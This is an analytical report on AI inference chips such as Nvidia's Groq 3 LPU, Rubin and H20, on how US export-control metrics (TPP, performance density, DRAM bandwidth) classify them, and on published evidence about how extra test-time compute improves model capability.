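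LPUs in the LPX rack can also help by running a small "draft" model that proposes the next few tokens. The large model on the Rubin GPUs checks these tokens all at once and keeps those that match what it would have generated. Checking several tokens together lets the GPU reuse each weight across them, as in prefill, and only the proposed tokens travel between the racks.

Nvidia projects that adding LPX racks can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its previous-generation rack, the GB200 NVL72. The projection assumes a trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens of context, generating 400 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, GPUs run small batches and leave most of their arithmetic capacity unused. The case for LPUs is weaker at ordinary speeds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that LPUs could make up as much as 25% of the chips in an installation, with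 GPUs making up the rest, according to More Than Moore. Futurum Group reports that Cerebras will similarly pair its CS-4 with AMD's Helios racks and Amazon's Trainium chips.

### What an LPU cannot do alone

A single LPU cannot hold any large model. The weights alone of a dense 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits would fill 140 of them. A full LPX rack has 128 GB of SRAM, which would leave 58 GB for KV caches. Llama 3 70B needs 160 kilobytes of cache per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 16 GB, and the rack could serve three such users at once.

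The largest models need far more LPUs. DeepSeek-R1's feed-forward layers contain 669 billion weights, which StorageReview estimates would need roughly five LPX racks, or about 1,280 chips. That estimate is slightly low, because the weights take up 669 GB in 8 bits and five racks hold 640 GB. Three Rubin GPUs have enough memory for the whole model. Each LPX rack also has 12 TB of DDR5, the memory used in ordinary servers, but a model running from it would lose the speed that makes the LPU worth buying.

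LPUs are also a poor choice for processing long prompts, because one LPU does 8-bit arithmetic at about 60% of the speed of an H100 and 7% of the speed of a Rubin GPU.

### The specifications side by side

The table gives each maker's specifications where available. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The table's figures for the H100 and H200 don't include this assumption, so they are half as high as Nvidia's. The H20's figures come from Wccftech, the LPU's arithmetic speed from StorageReview, the Ascend figures from Epoch AI and the area of the H100's die from FPSBench's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe 96 GB*. The Cerebras arithmetic speed is one third of the CS-4's total in a company announcement on the AI Infra Summit (2026) site. That total counts "AI compute" without specifying 8-bit operations, so the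 ratio for the wafer is only a rough guide.

| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillion/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (TB/s) | Die area (mm²) | Purpose | Bytes per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 814 | Training and inference | 0.0017 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB HBM3e | 4.8 | 0.9 | 814 | Training and inference | 0.0024 |
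| H20 | 296 | 96 GB HBM3 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 814 | Chinese market | 0.0135 |
| Rubin GPU | 17,500 | 288 GB HBM4 | 19.2 | 3 | – | Training and inference | 0.0011 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,200 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | 2.5 | – | Fast decode beside Rubin | 0.125 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 250,000 | 44 GB SRAM | 43,200 | 0.9 per rack of three | Whole wafer | Fast inference | 0.17 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB, probably LPDDR-like | 1.6 | – | Two of about 400 | Prefill | 0.0016 |
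| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB HBM | 4.0 | – | Two of about 400 | Bandwidth-heavy work such as decode | 0.004 |

*The table omits figures marked with a dash.*

The last column divides memory bandwidth by arithmetic speed to give the number of bytes a chip can fetch per operation. A dense 8-bit model writing a single answer needs 0.5 bytes per operation. Dividing 0.5 by a chip's ratio therefore gives its break-even batch size, the number of simultaneous answers at which memory bandwidth stops limiting speed, ignoring the KV cache. This is about 295 answers for the H100, 37 for the H20 and 4 for the LPU, so a chip with a high ratio can stay busy with only a few users.

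The ratio is a poor guide to a chip's speed. The H20's ratio is eight times the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is only 19% higher. Almost all of the difference in ratio comes from Nvidia reducing the H20's arithmetic speed. Halving that speed again would double the ratio without making the chip decode any faster. Rubin has the lowest ratio in the table, yet it moves data from memory almost five times as fast as the H20.

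The ratio also omits memory capacity, so the LPU looks much better in that column than it does when someone tries to load a large model. Number format matters too, since IFP notes that an H200 can store weights in 4 bits and calculate with them in 8, which halves the traffic from memory without changing any figure in the table.

### Is there a clear line between the two?

The distinction between training and inference chips is blurred in the middle of the table. The Ascend 950PR is designed for inference, but its ratio of 0.0016 is almost the same as that of the H100, which companies have used to train many leading models. The similarity makes sense because prefill and training both benefit from fast arithmetic. Huawei's chip for decode uses the same dies with faster memory.

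The H20 is also hard to classify as either an inference chip or a training chip. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and Tencent stated in the README for one of its open models that it trained the model on H20s.

Cerebras (2024) introduced the WSE-3 as "purpose built for training the industry's largest AI models", but the company now promotes the WSE-3 Turbo for its inference speed. The Turbo has the same number of cores and the same amount of SRAM as the WSE-3, apparently with a clock twice as fast.

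The best machines for serving large models to many users are often also built for training. Nvidia says that a Vera Rubin NVL72 can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs its GB200 predecessor needs and serve them at a tenth of the cost per token. Fast links between GPUs are a large part of the reason. A GB200 rack links 72 GPUs, while an H200 server links eight, which is too few to hold the largest mixture-of-experts models with memory to spare.

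The GB200's advantage over the H200 at inference depends partly on the speed each user gets. Nvidia advertised the GB200 as 30 times better. IFP found that this claim assumed 4-bit arithmetic, poorly connected H200s and a very fast response for each user, and ignored the H200's lower price. After correcting for these, IFP estimated that the two chips perform nearly equally per dollar for many workloads. For large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds, the industry experts it consulted still gave the GB200 an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times.

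The distinction between inference and training chips is clearest for the LPU. Training a 13-billion-parameter model can take roughly 2.6 TB of memory, which would fit on 33 H100s but would fill the SRAM of nearly 5,300 LPUs, or more than 20 racks.

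## How the export rules measure a chip

American export law has no category for inference chips. BIS decides whether to put a processor on its control list mainly by how much arithmetic the chip can do and how much silicon it uses. BIS considers memory bandwidth only in measures it added later. The H20 therefore falls just outside the list and the Groq 3 LPU falls well inside it, although no American rule counts the memory that makes the LPU fast.

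### Total processing performance

Entry 3A090 measures arithmetic by total processing performance, or TPP. BIS printed the full entry in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with this formula:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Datasheets usually count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet speed by the number of bits. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

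The formula includes bit length because most accelerators run about twice as fast when they halve the precision of their numbers. Without it, the same chip would look twice as powerful in 8 bits as in 16. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the exporter must use the highest value. BIS also excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros, so the H100's TPP is 15,832, half of what Nvidia's headline speed would give.

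BIS introduced TPP in October 2023. The 2022 rule had used a similar product of bits and operations, but exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS agreed that the term was ambiguous. TPP is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it ignores the time a chip spends waiting for memory. This is a reasonable approximation for pre-training but a poor one for small-batch decode.

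### Performance density and the two bands

The second measure relates arithmetic to silicon:

**performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced processors. HBM stacks consist of memory dies, so their area does not count. SRAM built into the processor counts because it is on the logic die.

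Entry 3A090 has two bands for processors. The upper band, 3A090.a, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The lower band, 3A090.b, covers a chip with a density below 5.92 and either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a performance density of exactly 5.92 would measure about 811 mm², almost the same as the H100's 814 mm² die. The density limit therefore covers smaller chips that have as much TPP for their size as a full-sized die at the TPP limit.

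The 2023 rule was less strict for the lower band. An exporter could send a data-centre chip in that band to China without a licence if it notified BIS first and the government did not object within 25 days. BIS also excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so that the limits would not gradually take in ordinary graphics cards.

### Why BIS dropped link speed and added density

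Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both 4,800 on the older arithmetic measure and 600 GB/s in its links to other chips. According to CSIS, the A800 and H800, the slower-linked versions Nvidia sold to China, had links of 400 GB/s or less.

In 2023 BIS wrote that some chips outside the original limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control because their arithmetic performance alone was now enough to qualify. BIS cited public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the earlier rule as reasons for the change. CSIS says more specifically that link speed was too easy to game. A manufacturer could understate it, or sell chips with "configurable" links that the buyer could adjust afterwards.

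The published rule is confusing about the transfer rate. One commenter asked how to calculate it, and BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. Neither the revised entry nor the version BIS printed in 2025 contains such a parameter.

BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips to replace a large one. If a company cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would fall in the upper band. The density limit does not apply below a TPP of 1,600, so ten equal pieces, with a TPP of about 1,583 each, would be exempt. The buyer would need ten packages, and many more links, to do the work of one chip. BIS considered this enough of a deterrent for training, where communication between chips slows the work. Independent copies of a small model can process queries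 on separate chips without that slowdown.

BIS chose these limits with training in mind. It explained the new thresholds under a heading about ensuring control of chips "for AI training", and described the lower band as chips that a buyer with enough resources could use to train large AI systems.

### Where real chips fall

The table applies the measures to the chips compared in the previous section, using the same specifications. It includes Huawei's chips for reference because Huawei can sell them to Chinese customers without an American export licence.

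| Chip | TPP | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Place in 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Upper band |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Upper band |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Outside |
| Rubin GPU | At least 140,000 | – | 19,200 | Upper band |
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | – | None beside the chip | Upper band |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | About 10 | 1,600 | Upper band |
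| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | About 10 | 4,000 | Upper band |

*A dash marks a chip whose die area the comparison does not include. A TPP of 4,800 or more settles the matter without it.*

The H20 falls narrowly outside the controls on both measures. Its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400. Just above 2,400, the lower band starts at a density of 1.6, so the H20's density of 2.9 would have put it in that band. Below 2,400, the density limit rises to 3.2, and the H20 stays under it partly because Nvidia kept the H100's large die. A chip with the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 mm² would have been in the lower band.

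The H100 and H200 are identical on both measures, although the H200 has faster memory. The H20 would still fall outside 3A090 if Nvidia gave it the memory of a Rubin GPU, which is nearly five times as fast as its current memory.

Density can favour designs that rely on SRAM. Adding SRAM to a processor makes the die larger without adding arithmetic, which lowers the density. An 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 2,300 has a density just under 2.9, and 3A090 does not cover it however much of the die is SRAM. The Groq 3 LPU is far outside this gap, because its 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second give it twice the TPP that puts a chip in the upper band regardless of density. A designer could aim for the gap to keep a decode chip off the list, but the chip would be slow at reading prompts, and holding a large model would take many of them.

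### Controlling memory by itself

In December 2024, BIS added a third part to the entry, 3A090.c, which covers HBM. The measure is memory bandwidth density, the bandwidth of a memory stack or package divided by its area. HBM above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China.

Modern HBM easily exceeds this limit. The H100's five stacks supply 3,350 GB/s, or 670 GB/s each. To avoid the control, each stack would have to cover at least 335 mm², more than 40% of the area of the H100's processor, and real stacks are far smaller. According to CSIS, the limit also covers HBM2E, which is older than the H100's HBM3. Chinese manufacturers had not mastered HBM2E at the time, and Huawei's leading AI processors depended on Samsung's supply.

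BIS exempted HBM already packaged with a processor if the combined device's main function is processing. Without this exemption, the memory control would have covered nearly every modern accelerator, whatever its TPP. The exemption does not apply to HBM attached to a simple control chip, so sellers cannot get around the rule by adding a token piece of logic.

Samsung therefore needed a licence to send Huawei loose HBM stacks, while Nvidia could still sell China an H20 with 96 GB of HBM3 mounted beside the processor. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to stop China from building its own accelerators, but it does little to limit the memory bandwidth China can use for inference. An imported H20 delivers 4 TB/s even if no one in China can make or buy the parts.

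### The April 2025 letters

The government closed this gap without changing 3A090. Nvidia reported in a securities filing that on 9 April 2025 officials told it to obtain a licence before sending H20s to China, to other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters or parent companies there. The requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials cited the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

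The numerical limits became public through a letter that Intel sent to its Chinese customers. investingLive, relaying a Financial Times report, listed three, any one of which was enough to require a licence:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more;
- input-output bandwidth, the chip's connections to everything else, of 1,100 GB/s or more; or
- a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more.

Under these limits, memory bandwidth alone can bring a chip under the controls, whatever its arithmetic speed. The H20 has nearly three times the DRAM bandwidth limit, and its memory and NVLink bandwidth together come to 4,900 GB/s. Its 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth would not have reached the input-output limit.

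Nvidia's filing and Intel's letter describe slightly different rules. A chip with 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and slow links would fall short of the H20, the benchmark in Nvidia's filing, but would exceed Intel's limit. The government may have given the companies different terms, or Nvidia may have simplified them. Officials can impose a limit by letter faster than they can amend the control list, but a company that has not received a letter cannot look up the limit in 3A090.

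The LPU would also exceed the reported limits, but because of its 2.5 TB/s of bandwidth to other chips rather than its memory, since the memory limit counts only DRAM. A smaller SRAM chip with slow links and a TPP in the gap described above could fall outside both the letters' limits and 3A090.

### Case-by-case review since January 2026

To qualify for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is about a quarter below each limit. A Rubin GPU has nearly seven times the TPP limit and three times the bandwidth limit, so license applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

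BIS defined total DRAM bandwidth as memory bandwidth "between the IC and dynamic random access memory (DRAM) ICs", where IC means integrated circuit. The definition includes both HBM beside the processor and ordinary graphics memory further away. If a chip reaches DRAM over its links to other devices, the exporter can leave that traffic out of the memory figure only if it is counted in the chip's "interconnect bandwidth". Exporters must report interconnect bandwidth, but BIS set no limit on it.

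SRAM inside a processor is not DRAM, and the definition does not mention it. The Groq 3 LPU moves 150 TB/s to and from its SRAM, which is 23 times the ceiling, but none of this counts. The LPX rack also contains DDR5, which is DRAM, but this cannot change the result because a single LPU would need 260 connections to reach 6,500 GB/s at the 25 GB/s that CSIS gives for traditional DRAM. The LPU's TPP of 9,600 is less than half the other ceiling. An application to send one to Shanghai therefore passes both numerical tests, although the chip needs a licence.

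A Cerebras wafer also keeps its model in SRAM, but it exceeds the TPP ceiling. The company lists a peak of 125,000 trillion operations a second for the WSE-3, which would mean a TPP of 1 million if the operations are 8-bit, and the newer WSE-3 Turbo is about twice as fast. The ceilings thus treat the two SRAM designs differently because of how much arithmetic each device can do, although both are built to generate answers quickly.

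Staying under the ceilings only makes an application eligible for review. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. The total TPP of the product exported to China may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. Military buyers do not qualify, and other buyers must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so companies that make chips abroad would have to import them first, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

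It is unclear whether the new policy covers the H20. The chip's TPP and DRAM bandwidth are under both ceilings, and BIS wrote in the rule's summary that the policy covers the H200, its equivalents and "less advanced chips". But the operative policy appears under a heading for items in the section of the regulations that covers 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and the H20 belongs to neither. Its licence requirement comes from the April 2025 letter. It would be odd to treat an H20 more harshly than an H200, and officials probably would not, but the text does not rule it out.

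### Does the LPU have to have been on sale in January 2026?

The summary of the January rule also includes the condition that the chips be "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as covering chips on sale in the United States as of 13 January 2026. Pillsbury lists US commercial availability as a requirement. If the date is binding, the Groq 3 LPU cannot qualify, because Nvidia announced full production of the LPX rack only in August.

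The operative text, which amends the regulations, has no such date. BIS requires the exporter to report how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States by the time of the application. The 50% cap is measured from when the chip "started shipping" to those customers. A chip launched after January 2026 can meet both conditions once it has American sales. On this reading, the LPU becomes eligible as Nvidia delivers racks in the United States, and the number it may send to China grows with those deliveries. Racks that a customer installs in Europe would not count.

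Operative text ordinarily outweighs a summary in American law, which supports treating the LPU as eligible. This may matter less in practice, because BIS and the other reviewing agencies can still refuse an application under case-by-case review, and an official who believed the policy was meant for chips of the H200's generation could give that as a reason.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

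BIS set out the November 2026 licence requirement for data centres in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The requirement applies if the exporter knows a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications for these licences case by case.

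Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. It applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work between them, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between neighbouring buildings on the same network. The control also applies after delivery, so an operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese ones. Existing providers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

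BIS described the danger as computing power that Chinese companies could use for the "training or running" of advanced models, so inference is part of the rules' stated purpose. But the threshold measures only arithmetic performance, so chips under it can have very different amounts of memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP | Their combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
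| Rubin GPU | 86 | 1,650 |
| H100 | 758 | 2,540 |
| H200 | 758 | 3,640 |
| H20, if it counts | 5,068 | 20,270 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,250 | 187,500, all SRAM |

Under the same threshold, a Chinese company could rent H200s with more than twice the total memory bandwidth of the Rubin GPUs available to it. For LPUs, the threshold is close to the size of one useful installation. DeepSeek-R1's feed-forward weights would roughly fit in five LPX racks, which contain 1,280 chips with a combined TPP of about 12.3 million. If a foreign data centre reserved that system for a Chinese customer, the chips would need a licence, even without the Rubin GPUs that handle attention.

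The control covers chips in 3A090 other than loose HBM, computers in the matching entry 4A090, related items elsewhere on the list, and associated software and technology. The H20 is none of these, so shipping H20s does not trigger the new requirement. It is less clear whether H20s in a data centre that also has listed chips would count toward the 12,000,000 limit. If they count, about 5,000 of them would exhaust it. If only listed chips count, a Chinese customer could rent any number of H20s alongside 757 H200s.

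The April 2025 letter leaves a similar gap. As Nvidia describes it, the letter covers H20s bound for China or for Chinese-owned companies, so it would not cover H20s that a Malaysian company bought for a data centre in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese laboratory. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, but these too apply only to listed items.

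The data-centre requirement does not apply to inference for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. An operator can therefore run a Chinese retailer's recommendations on any number of H200s, but needs a licence if the same customer uses more than 757 of them to run a large language model.

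## What test-time compute adds to capability

Whether governments should control inference chips depends partly on what extra inference adds to a model's capabilities. A company with more chips can serve more customers or get better answers from the same model. Developers get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, sampling many answers, searching with a checker, or running teams of agents.

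### Longer reasoning

The best-known early evidence that longer reasoning helps is a chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which shows the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates from the chart that 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. He found almost the same curve for Anthropic's first reasoning model, and for several OpenAI models on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI 1.

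A model has to learn to use the extra tokens. Ord calculates that reinforcement learning let early reasoning models make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than before. Most of their improvement came from that extra length rather than from better reasoning per token.

A model's weights limit what extra test-time compute can achieve. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) measured 19 models that each worked through a question once. On two easier mathematics tests, scores stopped rising before the models had used 10¹⁶ operations per question, equivalent to about 71,000 tokens from the dense 70-billion-parameter model used earlier to compare chips. Scores on AIME and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, kept rising up to much larger amounts of computation, but no amount of extra computation enabled a model to solve problems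 beyond its ability.

Longer reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked when a model changed its answer as its reasoning budget grew, and linked longer reasoning to models abandoning correct answers.

### Sampling many answers

If a model solves a task with probability p, it needs about 1/p independent attempts before a success becomes likely. With ten times as many attempts, it is therefore likely to solve tasks on which it succeeds a tenth as often. If a test has similar numbers of tasks at each tenfold step in p, every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning, with accuracy rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Tasks on which p is zero stay unsolved however many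 attempts the model makes.

The benefit of more attempts also depends on how accurately a checker can pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right once in 20 attempts, about 84% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in 1,000, only about 9% are. More attempts do not raise that 9%, because the ratio of correct to incorrect answers among those accepted stays the same.

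The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the most detailed recent measurements. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven sets of tasks. In the main experiment, six models attempted each task five times under each set of conditions. They had millions of tokens per attempt and could submit up to 999 answers.

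To test sampling, the researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the share of tasks solved rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. These figures count a task as solved if any run solved it, so they show what a user who could always identify a correct answer would get.

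### Search with a checker

A checker is more useful if it guides work in progress. Game-playing programs used checkers this way long before language models. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge the resulting positions, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined both jobs in one network. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached an estimated Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185. Without search, the same network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). Go suits this method because the rules determine the winner.

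Computer programs and formal proofs come close to having a perfect checker, since software can test them automatically. McFadyen and colleagues simulated such a checker by telling models whether each submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission with this feedback raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points without it.

However, a perfect checker does not help a model that has no new answers to submit. On FrontierMath, feedback made no statistically significant difference, and models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within three submissions. Without feedback, 94% of runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers and 6% because it ran out of tokens.

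### Teams of agents

Agents combine these methods over hours or days. One of the best-documented cases is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview read the published literature, proposed ideas and tested them with mathematical software. One agent dismissed the key idea too early, and a second found a way to make it work. The agents found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. An Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography gave occasional advice,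 mostly on project management.

In a second project, the model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It generated about a billion output tokens, which also cost roughly $100,000, and made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster. The first runs ended with output stating that the problem was too hard. After a researcher told the model that models tend to give up and need prompting, its later runs searched for new ideas. The project's success therefore depended on more than compute, and neither attack shows how much a cheaper run would have achieved.

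Checking the results limited the AES project more than the HAWK one. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so anyone can see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack in practice. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Teams of AI agents seem to gain mostly by using more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Splitting the work also lets the system handle more material than fits in one agent's context. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic found groups of agents and individual agents discover similar numbers of software vulnerabilities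 when they use the same number of tokens. The foundation expects real attacks to benefit more from coordination.

### How long the gains continue

McFadyen and colleagues also measured what happens when models get far more tokens than test designers usually allow.

| Test | Usual limit and tested limit (tokens) | Gain from the larger limit (points) | Solved with one long run | Solved with ten shorter runs, same total |
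|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

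*Averages over six models. Tests with a range of usual limits show the highest.*

The extra tokens helped a lot on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam and hardly at all on the other tests. However, the gains on those two tests varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual token limits were already high.

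Extra test-time compute helped more on cybersecurity tasks. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On a simulated 32-step attack, the oldest of five models levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

These results probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. A run counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no feedback and later switched to a wrong answer. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most tests.

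Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), a separate analysis of published test scores, found that performance levelled off in every half-year period examined, but that the token budget that gave the best score generally grew over time. The analysis did not cover repeated sampling, which may be why its plateaus look firmer than those of the long agent runs.

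When a model's score is still rising with more test-time compute, no single number describes what the model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI agents, discusses comparing models by the spending needed to reach a given score, but this works only for models that can reach that score.

### Exchanging inference for training compute

The trade-off between training and inference compute was known before reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that a developer could train with about a tenth of the compute and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a smaller model can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks if it uses its test-time compute well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes their work, adds that such gains depend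 on the task and on how the system checks its answers.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

**effective compute = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off between training and inference compute on more recent models. To score 70% on the hardest part of GPQA, models trained with around 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while models trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which fits Ord's formula almost exactly. But his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are rough because he compared different models and did not control for release date.

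Counting tokens also overstates the extra compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one, because the larger model uses more compute per token. If a developer divides a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between more parameters and more text, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Generating fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller model then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute as running the larger one. The correction is smaller for many mixture-of-experts models. For example, OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, but the larger model uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token.

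Suppose a company has a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and wants the performance of one trained with 10²⁶. By Ord's formula, it needs 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, extra orders of magnitude of inference, which is about 720 times as much. An answer that used 15,000 tokens would then use 10.8 million. At the earlier limit of 1,240 tokens a second for an H20 running the dense 70-billion-parameter model with 8,192 tokens of context, one chip would take about 2.4 hours to produce that answer instead of 12 seconds.

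Extra inference can't always replace training, for several reasons. If the model wrote those 10.8 million tokens as one chain at 30 tokens a second, it would take 100 hours, and the chain would exceed the context that most models can handle. The company could run many shorter chains in parallel, but the newest models benefit less from that. The model may also stop improving before it has used all the tokens. In Ord's example, 10,000 times as much inference raises a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to the level of one trained with 10²⁷, but he accepts that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at every inference budget, so the best performance still needs both.

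The rate at which inference can replace training compute also depends on the task. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per additional token as gpt-oss-20b, so extra inference was a poor substitute for training. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. When checking answers takes little compute, inference can replace much more training compute, but at a worse rate. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, repeated sampling with such checks can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute with up to a millionfold increase in inference compute.

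### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Ord distinguishes inference that serves a user's request, which he calls inference at deployment, from inference that a developer uses to improve its next model. The distinction matters because the two uses benefit different people.

With inference at deployment, the benefit goes to whoever pays for the computation. A user with ten times the budget can get a better answer from the same model, but must pay again for every request. A country that downloads a model with published weights can improve its performance without training anything, but it needs chips for every task it wants done better. Because operators can spread this work over many small data centres, Ord expects export controls to be less effective. His argument is stronger against limits on large clusters than against limits on the total number of chips, because spreading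 the work does not reduce the number of chips needed.

When a developer uses inference during training, it spends the compute once and keeps the result in the weights. Ord describes iterated distillation and amplification, a training loop similar to Somala's. The developer lets a model search or reason for longer, trains a new model to give the improved answers directly (distillation), and repeats.

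AlphaGo Zero showed how much a program can improve at a game by training on the results of its own search. It started with no knowledge of Go and played 25,000 games against itself in each cycle, using search to choose its moves. Its network then learned to predict those moves. Within 36 hours it had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and it levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord thinks that language models might improve in a similar way, but wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to do this successfully. He expects the method to work best in mathematics and programming, if it works at all, because open-ended work lacks the fixed rules for judging success that Go has.

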